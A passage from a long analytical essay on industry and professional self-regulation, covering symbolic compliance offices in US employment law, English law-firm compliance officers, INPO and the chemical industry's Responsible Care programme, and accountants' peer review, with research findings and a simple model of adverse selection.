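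Specialists offered employers plenty of advice. A 1974 article in the *Harvard Business Review* promised to make an employer's programme "court-proof" and recommended appointing at least an affirmative action officer. By the end of the decade the management writer Kenneth Marino counted 33 new anti-discrimination practices in wide use. Because the courts were unpredictable, Marino advised employers to show a "good-faith effort", chiefly by setting up a special office. After the commission's 1980 guidelines defined sexual harassment without suggesting how to prevent it, management writers recommended training, published policies and grievance procedures.

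The people giving this advice stood to gain from it, because every new office brought their profession jobs and budgets. Dobbin and Sutton report that specialists exaggerated the risk of litigation to win resources from top managers. Employers did face lawsuits, but one that relied on personnel journals would probably have overestimated the danger, hired more staff and adopted more procedures than the law required.

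### Personnel associations and the spread of new offices

In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman (1990) traced formal grievance procedures for non-union employees through 52 organisations. She concluded that the procedures spread because the civil rights laws of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. This effect is broader than compliance with a specific rule, since employees can use a grievance procedure for complaints unrelated to race or sex.

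Her 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a national survey of 346 organisations to study how they created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. Dobbin and Sutton cite her finding that the average corporate affirmative action office had fewer than two employees, compared with more than seven in public agencies. An office of one or two people may be only symbolic, though one capable person can also change how a company recruits.

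Dobbin and Sutton studied how such offices spread, using 279 public, private and non-profit employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia. They asked each employer when it had created various departments and traced its history year by year from 1955 to 1985. They then estimated what raised the yearly rate at which employers without an equal-opportunity office created one. The first equal-opportunity offices or officers in the sample appeared in 1968, and 40% of the employers had one by 1985. Offices for employee benefits and for health and safety, two other fields where Congress had passed complicated new laws, became roughly twice as common between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s.

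Employers that belonged to a personnel association created equal-opportunity offices at about 1.7 times the rate of comparable non-members (coefficient 0.54, standard error 0.23), with a 95% range of 1.1 to 2.7 times. They created benefits offices at about 2.6 times the rate of non-members. Having a personnel department did not make an employer more likely to create an equal-opportunity office, perhaps because personnel managers preferred to take on the new work themselves. An association thus seems to have spread practices that its members' own departments would not necessarily have proposed. But employers already anxious about discrimination may have been more likely to join, which would exaggerate the association's influence.

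Lawyers mattered most before 1972, when employers with a legal department created equal-opportunity offices at about 7.5 times the rate of those without one. The ratio fell to about 2.7 in 1972–80, and after 1980 there was no clear difference. By then employers of many kinds were creating such offices, including those without a lawyer to warn them.

No major new law affected labour relations offices, which deal with unions, between 1955 and 1985, and Dobbin and Sutton found no general increase in them. This suggests that large organisations were not simply adding departments of every sort. It makes the employment laws a more convincing cause of the growth of other departments, although personnel fashions could still have favoured some departments over others.

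After 1981 the Reagan administration halved the staff of the agency that oversaw affirmative action and told the equal employment commission to cut back on lawsuits, but employers kept creating equal-opportunity offices at about the same rate. Dobbin and Sutton attribute this to a change in how managers defended the offices. Personnel writers presented them as protection against lawsuits in the early 1970s, but by the 1980s promoted them as a way to use talent better and gain from a diverse workforce. This explanation is plausible, but the effect of the new arguments is hard to separate from that of continuing fear of the courts, because employees could still sue whatever the administration did.

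Dobbin, Sutton and colleagues (1993), in *Equal Opportunity Law and the Construction of Internal Labor Markets*, found the same influence on ordinary promotion. They studied six practices, including job descriptions, performance evaluations and job ladders, which set out the steps from one post to the next. Economists had argued that firms used such systems to keep workers whose skills were useful mainly to their current employer. Dobbin and colleagues found that equal-opportunity law, including Title VII, drove the spread of these practices after 1964, even after allowing for the factors economists emphasised. Employers had also tried quotas and tests, but courts and legislators discouraged both in the early 1970s, which left formal promotion rules as the safer choice.

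These studies counted structures and did not measure fairness. Dobbin, Edelman and colleagues (1988) state in *Expansion of Due Process in Organizations* that they measured whether employers adopted formal protections, not how much anyone used them.

### How courts came to accept the remedies

The last step in Edelman's theory matters most to employees, because someone with a genuine complaint can lose if the employer has made a gesture that satisfies the judge. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999) examined this step through grievance procedures in *The endogeneity of legal regulation*. They found that stories circulated about how well these procedures shielded employers from liability, independently of whether the procedures reduced discrimination. They called such a story a "rational myth", meaning a belief that sounds sensible and spreads without much proof. Courts could then make the myth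 true by giving employers credit for having a grievance procedure, which made adopting one a sound legal precaution even if the original advice had little basis.

The Supreme Court's harassment cases show both the change and its limits. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the bank argued that it should not be liable because the employee had not used its grievance procedure. The Court disagreed, noting that the procedure apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. But the justices added that the bank's argument would have been much stronger if the procedure had been better designed to encourage victims to come forward.

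In 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a formal defence in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer can escape liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct such behaviour and the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. The defence is not available if the harassment ended in a concrete penalty such as dismissal. The city lost in *Faragher* despite having a written policy, because it had never distributed the policy to the lifeguards concerned.

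Lower courts were often less careful, according to Edelman and four co-authors in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They analysed 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and distinguished three levels of acceptance. A judge may mention an employer's anti-discrimination structure, treat it as relevant to the case, or defer to it, inferring that the employer behaved fairly without examining whether the structure worked. Deference became more common over the period. This is good evidence for the final step of the theory, but published opinions cover a small and unusual share of disputes. Most cases settle, and employees whose firms have weak procedures may never reach a lawyer.

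Courts similarly use medical guidelines to judge reasonable care. But a guideline on treating an infection usually rests on some evidence about patient outcomes. Personnel managers had recommended grievance procedures for years before anyone measured how the procedures affected the employees they were meant to protect.

### Which practices changed who became a manager

Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly published the first systematic test in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). They combined a survey of 708 private workplaces with the reports those workplaces filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002, which list managers by race and sex. They could then compare the make-up of a workplace's management before and after it adopted a practice, while accounting for national trends.

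The most effective practices made someone responsible for results. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%, a Black woman by 27%, and a Black man by 12%. Appointing full-time diversity staff also helped all three groups, and affirmative action plans brought smaller gains.

A percentage increase in odds differs from a rise in percentage points. If white women held 20% of management jobs, their odds were 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. A 19% increase would raise the odds to 0.2975, or a share of about 23%. If Black women held 2% of the jobs, the 27% increase in their odds would raise their share to only about 2.5%. Committees therefore made a real difference, but representation remained far from equal.

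Diversity training and performance ratings that scored managers on diversity did the least. Networking programmes had modest and mixed effects. Mentoring raised the odds for Black women by about a quarter but did not clearly help the other two groups. All four measures worked better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for diversity. Unlike an outside consultant's short training course, a committee can follow up a year later and ask why a department still has no Black managers.

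A workplace may set up a committee just after hiring a chief executive who wants more women in management, and some of the later increase may be due to the chief executive. Comparing each workplace with its own past accounts for lasting differences between employers, but not for a change in attitude that coincides with a new programme. The same bias should make training look more effective too, but training showed little effect. The difference between practices is therefore more convincing than the exact size of any one effect.

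Grievance procedures did worse in a later study, *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019), which followed 805 companies over 32 years. Dobbin and Kalev tracked the number of women in management rather than complaints, because complaints can rise when recording improves. Harassed women often leave, so a programme that reduced harassment should keep more of them. The number of women managers fell after companies introduced harassment grievance procedures or training that told employees which behaviour was forbidden. It rose after training that taught managers to notice trouble and intervene.

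The researchers cite surveys in which people who complained often faced retaliation and were seldom satisfied with the outcome. The number of women managers is an indirect measure, and other events could have affected it. But if the result is even roughly right, personnel professionals persuaded employers to adopt and courts to reward a remedy that often made things worse for the women it was meant to protect.

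### Whether it matters who is in charge of compliance

Companies are staffed with professionals partly in the hope that they will bring their values with them. In 1963 the sociologist Richard Quinney found some support for this among individual retail pharmacists, whose prescription violations were related to whether they saw themselves mainly as professionals or as businesspeople. But a pharmacist who owns a shop can act on a professional conscience more easily than an employee can.

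*Professionalism, Organizations, and Compliance* (1993) examined professionalism among the people running 410 Australian nursing homes. It compared their orientation towards their profession, their values and their autonomy. Of these, only autonomy directly affected whether a home complied with the law. Any influence of professional orientation depended on how complex the organisation was, and the home's culture also mattered.

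The study measured compliance using government inspectors' ratings, which is better than asking directors to rate themselves. Directors' own ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the inspectors', but the directors had seen the inspectors' ratings first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Nursing homes had a flat management structure, so a director's freedom to act may have affected daily care more directly than it would in a large corporation.

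The best comparison for large companies is *The Framing Effects of Professionalism* (Rosen, Parker and Nielsen, 2012), a survey of 999 large Australian businesses. It was not yet settled who should run compliance, so some firms used lawyers while others used finance chiefs, company secretaries, chief executives or compliance specialists. The researchers expected the profession of the person in charge to shape both how a company weighed the risks of breaking the law and what it did about them.

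Who was in charge of compliance made little difference. Companies with a lawyer in charge perceived more legal risk and tended to have manuals and training programmes. Those with a compliance specialist had more extensive compliance structures, but the researchers judged most of these structures to be merely formal and probably symbolic, so even the specialists may have changed little in practice. Companies already in legal trouble may also be more likely to appoint a lawyer, which would explain why companies with lawyers in charge perceived more risk.

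Specialists can also bring priorities that a regulator did not intend. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century increased their use of new and risky derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on another asset. They argue that the risk officers wanted to maximise returns to shareholders, and that traders policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk. A bank planning to trade more derivatives might have hired a risk officer for that reason, so the appointment may not have caused the increase. Still, when an employer makes one person responsible for a norm, everyone else may become less careful about it.

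### Law firms that complied and still fell short

A similar problem appeared in English law firms, where both the compliance staff and the people they supervised belonged to a profession with its own ethical code. In 2011 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, replaced many detailed rules with broad outcomes and left firms to decide how to achieve them. It also required each firm to appoint a compliance officer. For *New Governance Regulation and Lawyers* (2018), Aulakh and Kirkpatrick interviewed 24 of these officers to find out whether firms would take the new regime seriously or merely appear to.

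Researchers distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, or symbolic compliance, a firm adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–end decoupling, the firm carries out the policy, but the activity has little connection with the policy's purpose. For example, a company may investigate every harassment complaint by a method that drives women out of the firm. This failure is harder to detect because the company's records show that it followed the policy.

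All but four of the English firms gave the compliance job to a partner. Most checked case files more often, kept registers of risks and recorded breaches of the code. Some built prompts into their software so that a lawyer opening a new case had to complete the compliance steps. Half had earned or were seeking Lexcel, a quality mark from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional association, because it provided the guidance and checklists they needed. The Law Society thus gave firms a ready-made way to meet a vague requirement, much as American personnel associations had done.

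The firms also found commercial uses for the new systems. Managers could see when a lawyer had neglected a case, fallen behind with billing or failed to collect a debt. But Aulakh and Kirkpatrick found that firms did not use the systems to check professional standards. Many firms told lawyers about rule changes only when the lawyers needed to know, to avoid taking time from paid work. One compliance officer at an international firm feared that the average lawyer now thought less about ethical duties because the firm handled so much centrally.

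Aulakh and Kirkpatrick call this substantive compliance because firms had changed their daily work, but conclude that it only partly met the law's goals. Clients' experience had probably improved. Between 2007 and 2017, allegations the regulator upheld fell from over 1,400 to 400, and referrals to the disciplinary tribunal fell from 525 to 117. But the new regime started four years into that period, and the legal scholar Andrew Boon suggests that the regulator may have prosecuted fewer cases because vague outcomes make misconduct hard to prove.

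Lawyers' independence from their clients showed less sign of improving. Aulakh and Kirkpatrick cite research in which corporate lawyers had a poor understanding of independence and some said that clients did not expect it of them. There is no matching measure from before the 2011 reforms, so this does not prove that the reforms made lawyers less ethical. The firms also refused access to anyone but the compliance officers, who had an interest in describing their own work as effective. Even so, several officers volunteered that their work might be weakening other lawyers' sense of duty, which is more credible because it went against that interest.

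### When staff give a symbolic office real force

Edelman's critics can reply that an office created for show does not have to stay that way. Its staff need something to do, and they may believe in its purpose more than the executives who hired them. They learn which managers ignore complaints, and they can use the firm's written promises to argue for change. The 2006 study of diversity practices supports this reply. Staff and committees responsible for diversity, which a sceptic in 1975 might have dismissed as being for show, were the remedies followed by the broadest gains.

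Staff can also win executives' support by giving them a commercial reason to do what the law requires. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency lowered the permitted level of cotton dust, which causes a lung disease in textile workers. The industry fought the rule up to the Supreme Court and lost. Dobbin and Sutton describe managers at one company who reduced workers' exposure to the dust by automating production, and who persuaded their executives by documenting the gains in productivity.

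Staff who rely on a commercial argument have influence only while the figures support it. If cleaner air had slowed production, those managers would have needed the safety agency's backing. The English compliance officers also justified their work by its benefits to the business, and their systems came to track billing more closely than ethics. In the United States, equal-opportunity offices survived the Reagan administration's cuts in enforcement, but some employers reduced the affirmative action programmes those offices were created to run.

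## Nuclear power and chemicals: industries that inspected themselves after disasters

A compliance officer who annoys the chief executive may lose their job. A trade body can put pressure on chief executives directly, because its staff do not work for any one of them. American nuclear companies set one up, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979 after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American chemical companies used their existing trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

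The two industries had a similar problem, because a whole industry often suffers when one of its firms fails to control itself (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Each company therefore wants its rivals to be careful but would rather not pay for extra care itself. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, trade associations have imposed them only where the public and government already distrusted the industry or thought it unsafe. The nuclear companies responded by inspecting one another, while the chemical companies let each firm assess itself.

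### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

No law created INPO, and the companies that run the reactors pay for it. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had served under Hyman Rickover in the nuclear navy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes the nuclear navy's safety record as extraordinary.

INPO's pressure on plants starts with inspections. In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The inspectors include people who have run reactors at other companies, so the inspections are a form of peer review. They deal separately with workers, managers and senior executives, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences considers a large part of INPO's effectiveness. An inspector who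 met only the plant manager might never hear about a faulty valve that the night shift had learned to work around.

INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and does not publish the rating. Staff may speak more freely to an inspector whose report will not reach a newspaper or a lawyer. But people who live near a badly run plant don't learn its rating.

Other chief executives do learn about it. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where the executives of poorly performing stations explain to their peers what went wrong and how they will fix it (Claims Journal, 2010). Michael Morris, then head of the electricity company AEP, called INPO far more serious than any other organisation he was involved with and said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

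Reactor operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. In effect they insure one another, and a proposed insurance mutual for AI companies would create a similar shared stake. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. Devanney is scathing about the government regulator and may be too generous to INPO by comparison, but nuclear insurers have the same reason to want inspections as boiler insurers did.

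The industry's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can order a plant to close. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had by then twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. An executive who ignores INPO therefore risks an NRC inspection that could close the plant and cut off its revenue. King and Lenox borrow the phrase "regulatory gorilla in the closet" to describe the NRC's role. The Securities and Exchange Commission stands behind the American brokers' own regulator in a similar way.

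### Whether INPO made reactors safer

The fullest account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees. Rees carried out well over a hundred interviews. He describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a transformation afterward, in which INPO was a powerful force. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against them all. Interviews are a good way to learn how a private meeting puts pressure on an executive, but they cannot show how safe the plants would have become without INPO. People who built a system also tend to believe in it, so their accounts may overstate its effect.

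Reactors became more reliable. American nuclear plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, according to federal energy statistics. But output is only a rough guide to safety. A plant with few breakdowns has fewer emergencies, but a company can also raise output for a while by postponing maintenance. Meltdowns would be a more direct measure, but they are so rare that even decades without one are weak evidence of safety.

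These figures also don't isolate INPO's effect, because the government responded to the accident with more regulation and stricter enforcement over the same period, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts. The largest rise in output came in the 1990s, more than ten years after INPO began, when some states were also opening electricity markets to competition and owners had more to gain from keeping reactors running. INPO's training and inspections may have taken that long to raise output, but the timing alone isn't evidence that they did.

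There is also no group of similar plants outside INPO to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that almost every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at once, which makes its effect hard to identify. INPO probably helped, since its inspectors were competent and executives had strong reasons to listen to them, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused. Responsible Care is easier to evaluate because most chemical companies never joined.

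### Responsible Care without outside checks

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant told chemical companies apart, so even a careful firm could do little on its own to improve its reputation. Companies in other countries had similar worries. Responsible Care first appeared in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

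The American association, which later became the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. Firms accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning with the local community. The codes required activities but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

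Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association wrote in one of its publications that companies could "move at the pace that's right for them". It said it would expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits how far rival companies may agree to punish one another.

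The five questions for judging any such body show how far this design was from INPO's.

| Question | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Can firms stay outside? | In theory, but insurance would be very hard to get | Yes, and most did |
| Who inspects? | INPO teams that include staff from other plants | The firm itself |
| Who learns the result? | Other chief executives and, rarely, the NRC | The association |
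| What is the penalty? | Embarrassment before peers, and possibly a shutdown by the NRC | Expulsion, which the association never used |
| Which outside power backs it? | The NRC and insurers | None |

INPO also had an easier industry to organise. In 2011 only 26 companies ran American reactors, while the chemical association had about 180 members. For INPO's first two decades, government regulation shielded most electricity companies from competition, so they lost little by telling each other how to prevent a pump from failing. Chemical companies, by contrast, often competed for the same customers.

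### Why a dirty firm would want to join

An example shows how a scheme without checks produces adverse selection. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that membership is worth 10 to any firm because neighbours, customers and officials trust members more. Compliance costs a clean firm 4, since it already does most of what the codes require, and a dirty firm 15.

If nobody checks, a clean firm that joins and complies gains 10 − 4 = 6. A dirty firm would lose 5 by complying, so it joins without complying and gains 10, more than the clean firm. If the association always catches and expels rule-breakers before they benefit from membership, the dirty firm stays out rather than comply and lose 5. The clean firm still gains 6.

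No association catches everyone. Let q be the chance that it catches a firm that does nothing, and let F be any penalty beyond losing the benefit of membership. A firm that joins and does nothing can expect to gain

10 × (1 − q) − F × q

If expulsion is the only penalty, F is zero, and the dirty firm expects to gain from joining unless q is 100%. If the association catches half of such firms, the expected gain is still 5. A penalty of 10 on top of expulsion would reduce that gain to zero, and a penalty of 40 would do so even if the association caught only one firm in five. A regulator or an insurer matters so much to a trade body because it can add a penalty that makes up for imperfect inspection.

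The clean firm is also tempted to join and then stop complying, because it would gain 10 instead of 6. Economists call this moral hazard. Expulsion alone is enough to prevent it once q exceeds 40%, because an expelled clean firm loses the 6 it would have gained by complying.

A scheme can also get worse over time. Suppose outsiders notice that members are no cleaner than anyone else, so the value of membership falls to 3. The clean firm would now lose 1 by complying, so it leaves or stops trying, while the dirty firm still gains 3 from doing nothing.

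### Members polluted more and improved more slowly

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care attracted dirty firms and whether it improved them. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms took part in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

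King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This kept big plants from scoring worse just because of their size.

Firms that belonged to the scheme in 1990 were dirtier than others of similar size in the same lines of business. They were also larger and better known, so some probably joined because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The scheme had the mix of members that the example predicts, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join later or that clean ones were leaving.

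Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The estimated difference in yearly improvement was −0.045 (standard error 0.014), or about a ninth of the typical variation in improvement from firm to firm and year to year. Compared with the years before 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 10.8 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 1.7. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even though the programme may have contributed nothing to them.

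The evidence that Responsible Care made members worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to make them better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the estimated effect of membership was still negative but could have been due to chance. That comparison relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also question the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

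### More pollution but fewer accidents

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the kind of firm that joined it. They needed something that made a plant's owner more likely to join but did not otherwise affect pollution at that plant. One such factor was conditions at the owner's other plants. In their example, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect pollution in Louisiana.

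*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three years of that decline. The method would be unreliable if a company such as Dow used what it learned at plants in New Jersey to clean up plants in Louisiana, but that error would make membership look better than it was, so it can't easily explain a harmful effect.

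In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and found 304 in 23,780 yearly observations of 2,963 plants. Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 elsewhere. But after adjusting for which firms joined, they estimated that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69%.

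This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents could be due to chance. The estimate also implies that, without Responsible Care, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members had. That is possible if the most dangerous firms joined, but it is a lot to infer from a statistical adjustment. When the researchers matched similar plants instead, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. The programme may well have prevented accidents, but probably fewer than two-thirds of them.

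The adjustment depends on air pollution rules. Some firms emitted mainly pollutants that federal law already required them to cut, so Responsible Care's pollution code cost them little extra and they were more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that these rules should not affect accidents, because a device that burns off fumes does not prevent a fall or a build-up of pressure. That seems reasonable for the equipment itself, but a company that shuts down a plant to install pollution controls may also replace a worn pipe, which could prevent an accident.

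If both results are right, the most likely reason is that improving safety cost firms less and benefited them more. A serious accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance costs, whereas many of the emissions in the inventory were unregulated, so cutting them did not necessarily save money. Reducing emissions also often means redesigning a process or buying new equipment. Accidents, however, can fall just because managers are more attentive, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate.

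Responsible Care was better at getting managers' attention than at making them spend. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and those from leading firms used quarterly regional meetings to press the laggards to follow the codes. In terms of the earlier example, safety may have cost many members less than it was worth to them, so they did not need the threat of expulsion. Pollution control cost more than it returned, and the association could not change that.

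### What certification changed

In 2002 the industry answered its critics by announcing that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members also had to obtain third-party certification. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care to "achieve its promise".

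Later studies found little evidence that certification did this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement, so the result on emissions is more informative.

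These results cast some doubt on Toffel's suggestion that outside verification explains the success of ISO 14001, since Responsible Care added it without a measurable gain. One possible reason is that a certifier checks only whether a firm has a management system and follows it. If the system sets undemanding goals, the firm can pass every audit and pollute as much as before. Certification may also have come too late to show much effect, if members had already made the cheap improvements.

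Research on government programmes is also divided. In the 33/50 programme of the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes two studies of the programme. The first found significant reductions, but according to the second, the effect disappeared after controlling for changes over time that affected all firms.

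### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether committing to self-regulate improved compliance at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment.

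The two findings are compatible. A manager who expects inspectors to visit has a continuing reason to keep a promise, whereas one who promised in order to escape a penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. The NRC watched INPO's members constantly, even though it rarely needed to act on INPO's behalf. The pattern is a correlation, however, and facilities that volunteer without a threat may have had more conscientious managers to begin with.

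Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. These are usually the firms that an industry most needs to change. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, a presidential commission wrote that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports. A voluntary pledge would probably have had the least effect on those members.

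The commission considered an oil industry version of INPO. Its co-chair Bill Reilly said such a body might share its evaluations with insurers and government regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). That would have supplied the outside pressure that Responsible Care lacked. But Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that drilling methods vary more than reactors, that oil companies would worry about revealing trade secrets, and that competition law makes collective action riskier for them than for regulated electricity companies.

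The American Petroleum Institute (API) already wrote the oil industry's safety standards, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) concluded that lobbying had compromised API's work on standards. One industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could already meet. The federal government had long adopted API's standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses.

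Between 2004 and 2009, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American offshore oil and gas as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as evidence that regulation and company culture mattered more than the dangers of the work. For years API had opposed a rule requiring every operator in American waters to adopt a full safety management system, even though many already used one in the North Sea.

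## Auditors and brokers: self-regulation, scandal and public oversight

Nuclear power companies pay for INPO's inspections but cannot replace INPO with a more lenient inspector. A company that needs an audit has almost that freedom, because it chooses and pays its audit firm and may hire a different one the next year. An auditor who rejects a flattering profit figure may therefore lose the client. The harm from accepting the figure falls mostly on people the auditor never meets, such as the investors who rely on the audit, and may go undiscovered for years.

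Concern for reputation should restrain auditors, since audits by a firm known for approving false accounts are worth little. But the partners who make the decisions may have more at stake in one client than the firm as a whole does. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about half of it for work other than the audit. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had little reason to risk its reputation for Enron. But Enron was a huge account for the partners in Houston, and they overruled objections from Andersen's own accounting experts.

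### Peer review by the accountants' association

After a series of scandals in the 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, took charge of checking audit firms. Firms whose clients reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, had to join a special section of the AICPA and undergo a peer review every three years. The AICPA introduced mandatory reviews in 1988. Its former chair Charles Kaiser said self-regulation reduced "unnecessary, costly governmental intervention".

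Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers to see whether a firm had good quality controls and followed them. They did not directly test whether its audits had reached the right answer, and the AICPA barred them from examining audits that were the subject of a lawsuit. A firm could also choose its reviewer. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of them, a single audit firm had reviewed another. The AICPA banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other, and the researchers found no breaches. But even the Public Oversight Board, which monitored the system, reported in 2002 that people had come to see it as "clubby".

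Hilary and Lennox tested whether the reviews gave clients any information. Of the 1,001 firms, 453 received a clean opinion and 507 passed with at least one significant weakness. The other 41 received a "modified" or "adverse" opinion for serious failings. In one adverse case, reviewers found that five of the six audits they examined were substandard. Over the next 12 months, the number of SEC-registered clients rose by an average of 3.5% at firms with clean opinions and fell by 6.8% at firms with modified or adverse ones.

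These averages should be read with caution because 59% of the firms had one such client or none. To include firms with no such clients, the researchers divided each firm's net gain or loss by its number of clients plus one, so a firm that lost its only client counted as −50%. Counts of firms show the same pattern. Among firms with clean opinions, 60 had a net gain in clients and 29 had a net loss, while among the 41 worst-rated firms, 2 had a net gain and 12 had a net loss.

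A firm's opinion was not linked to whether it had gained or lost clients in the year before the opinion came out, which suggests that clients weren't simply leaving bad firms anyway. Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have audited accounts that the SEC later found misleading. Hilary and Lennox therefore have good evidence that the opinions were informative, though they don't show that the reviews improved audits.

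The result also depends on what clients want. Hilary and Lennox assume that the average client prefers a good auditor, because credible accounts make it cheaper to raise money. A company that is hiding losses would prefer a bad auditor, and a published list of weak auditors could help it find one. Peer review may therefore have helped honest companies choose an auditor but done little for investors in companies that were hiding losses.

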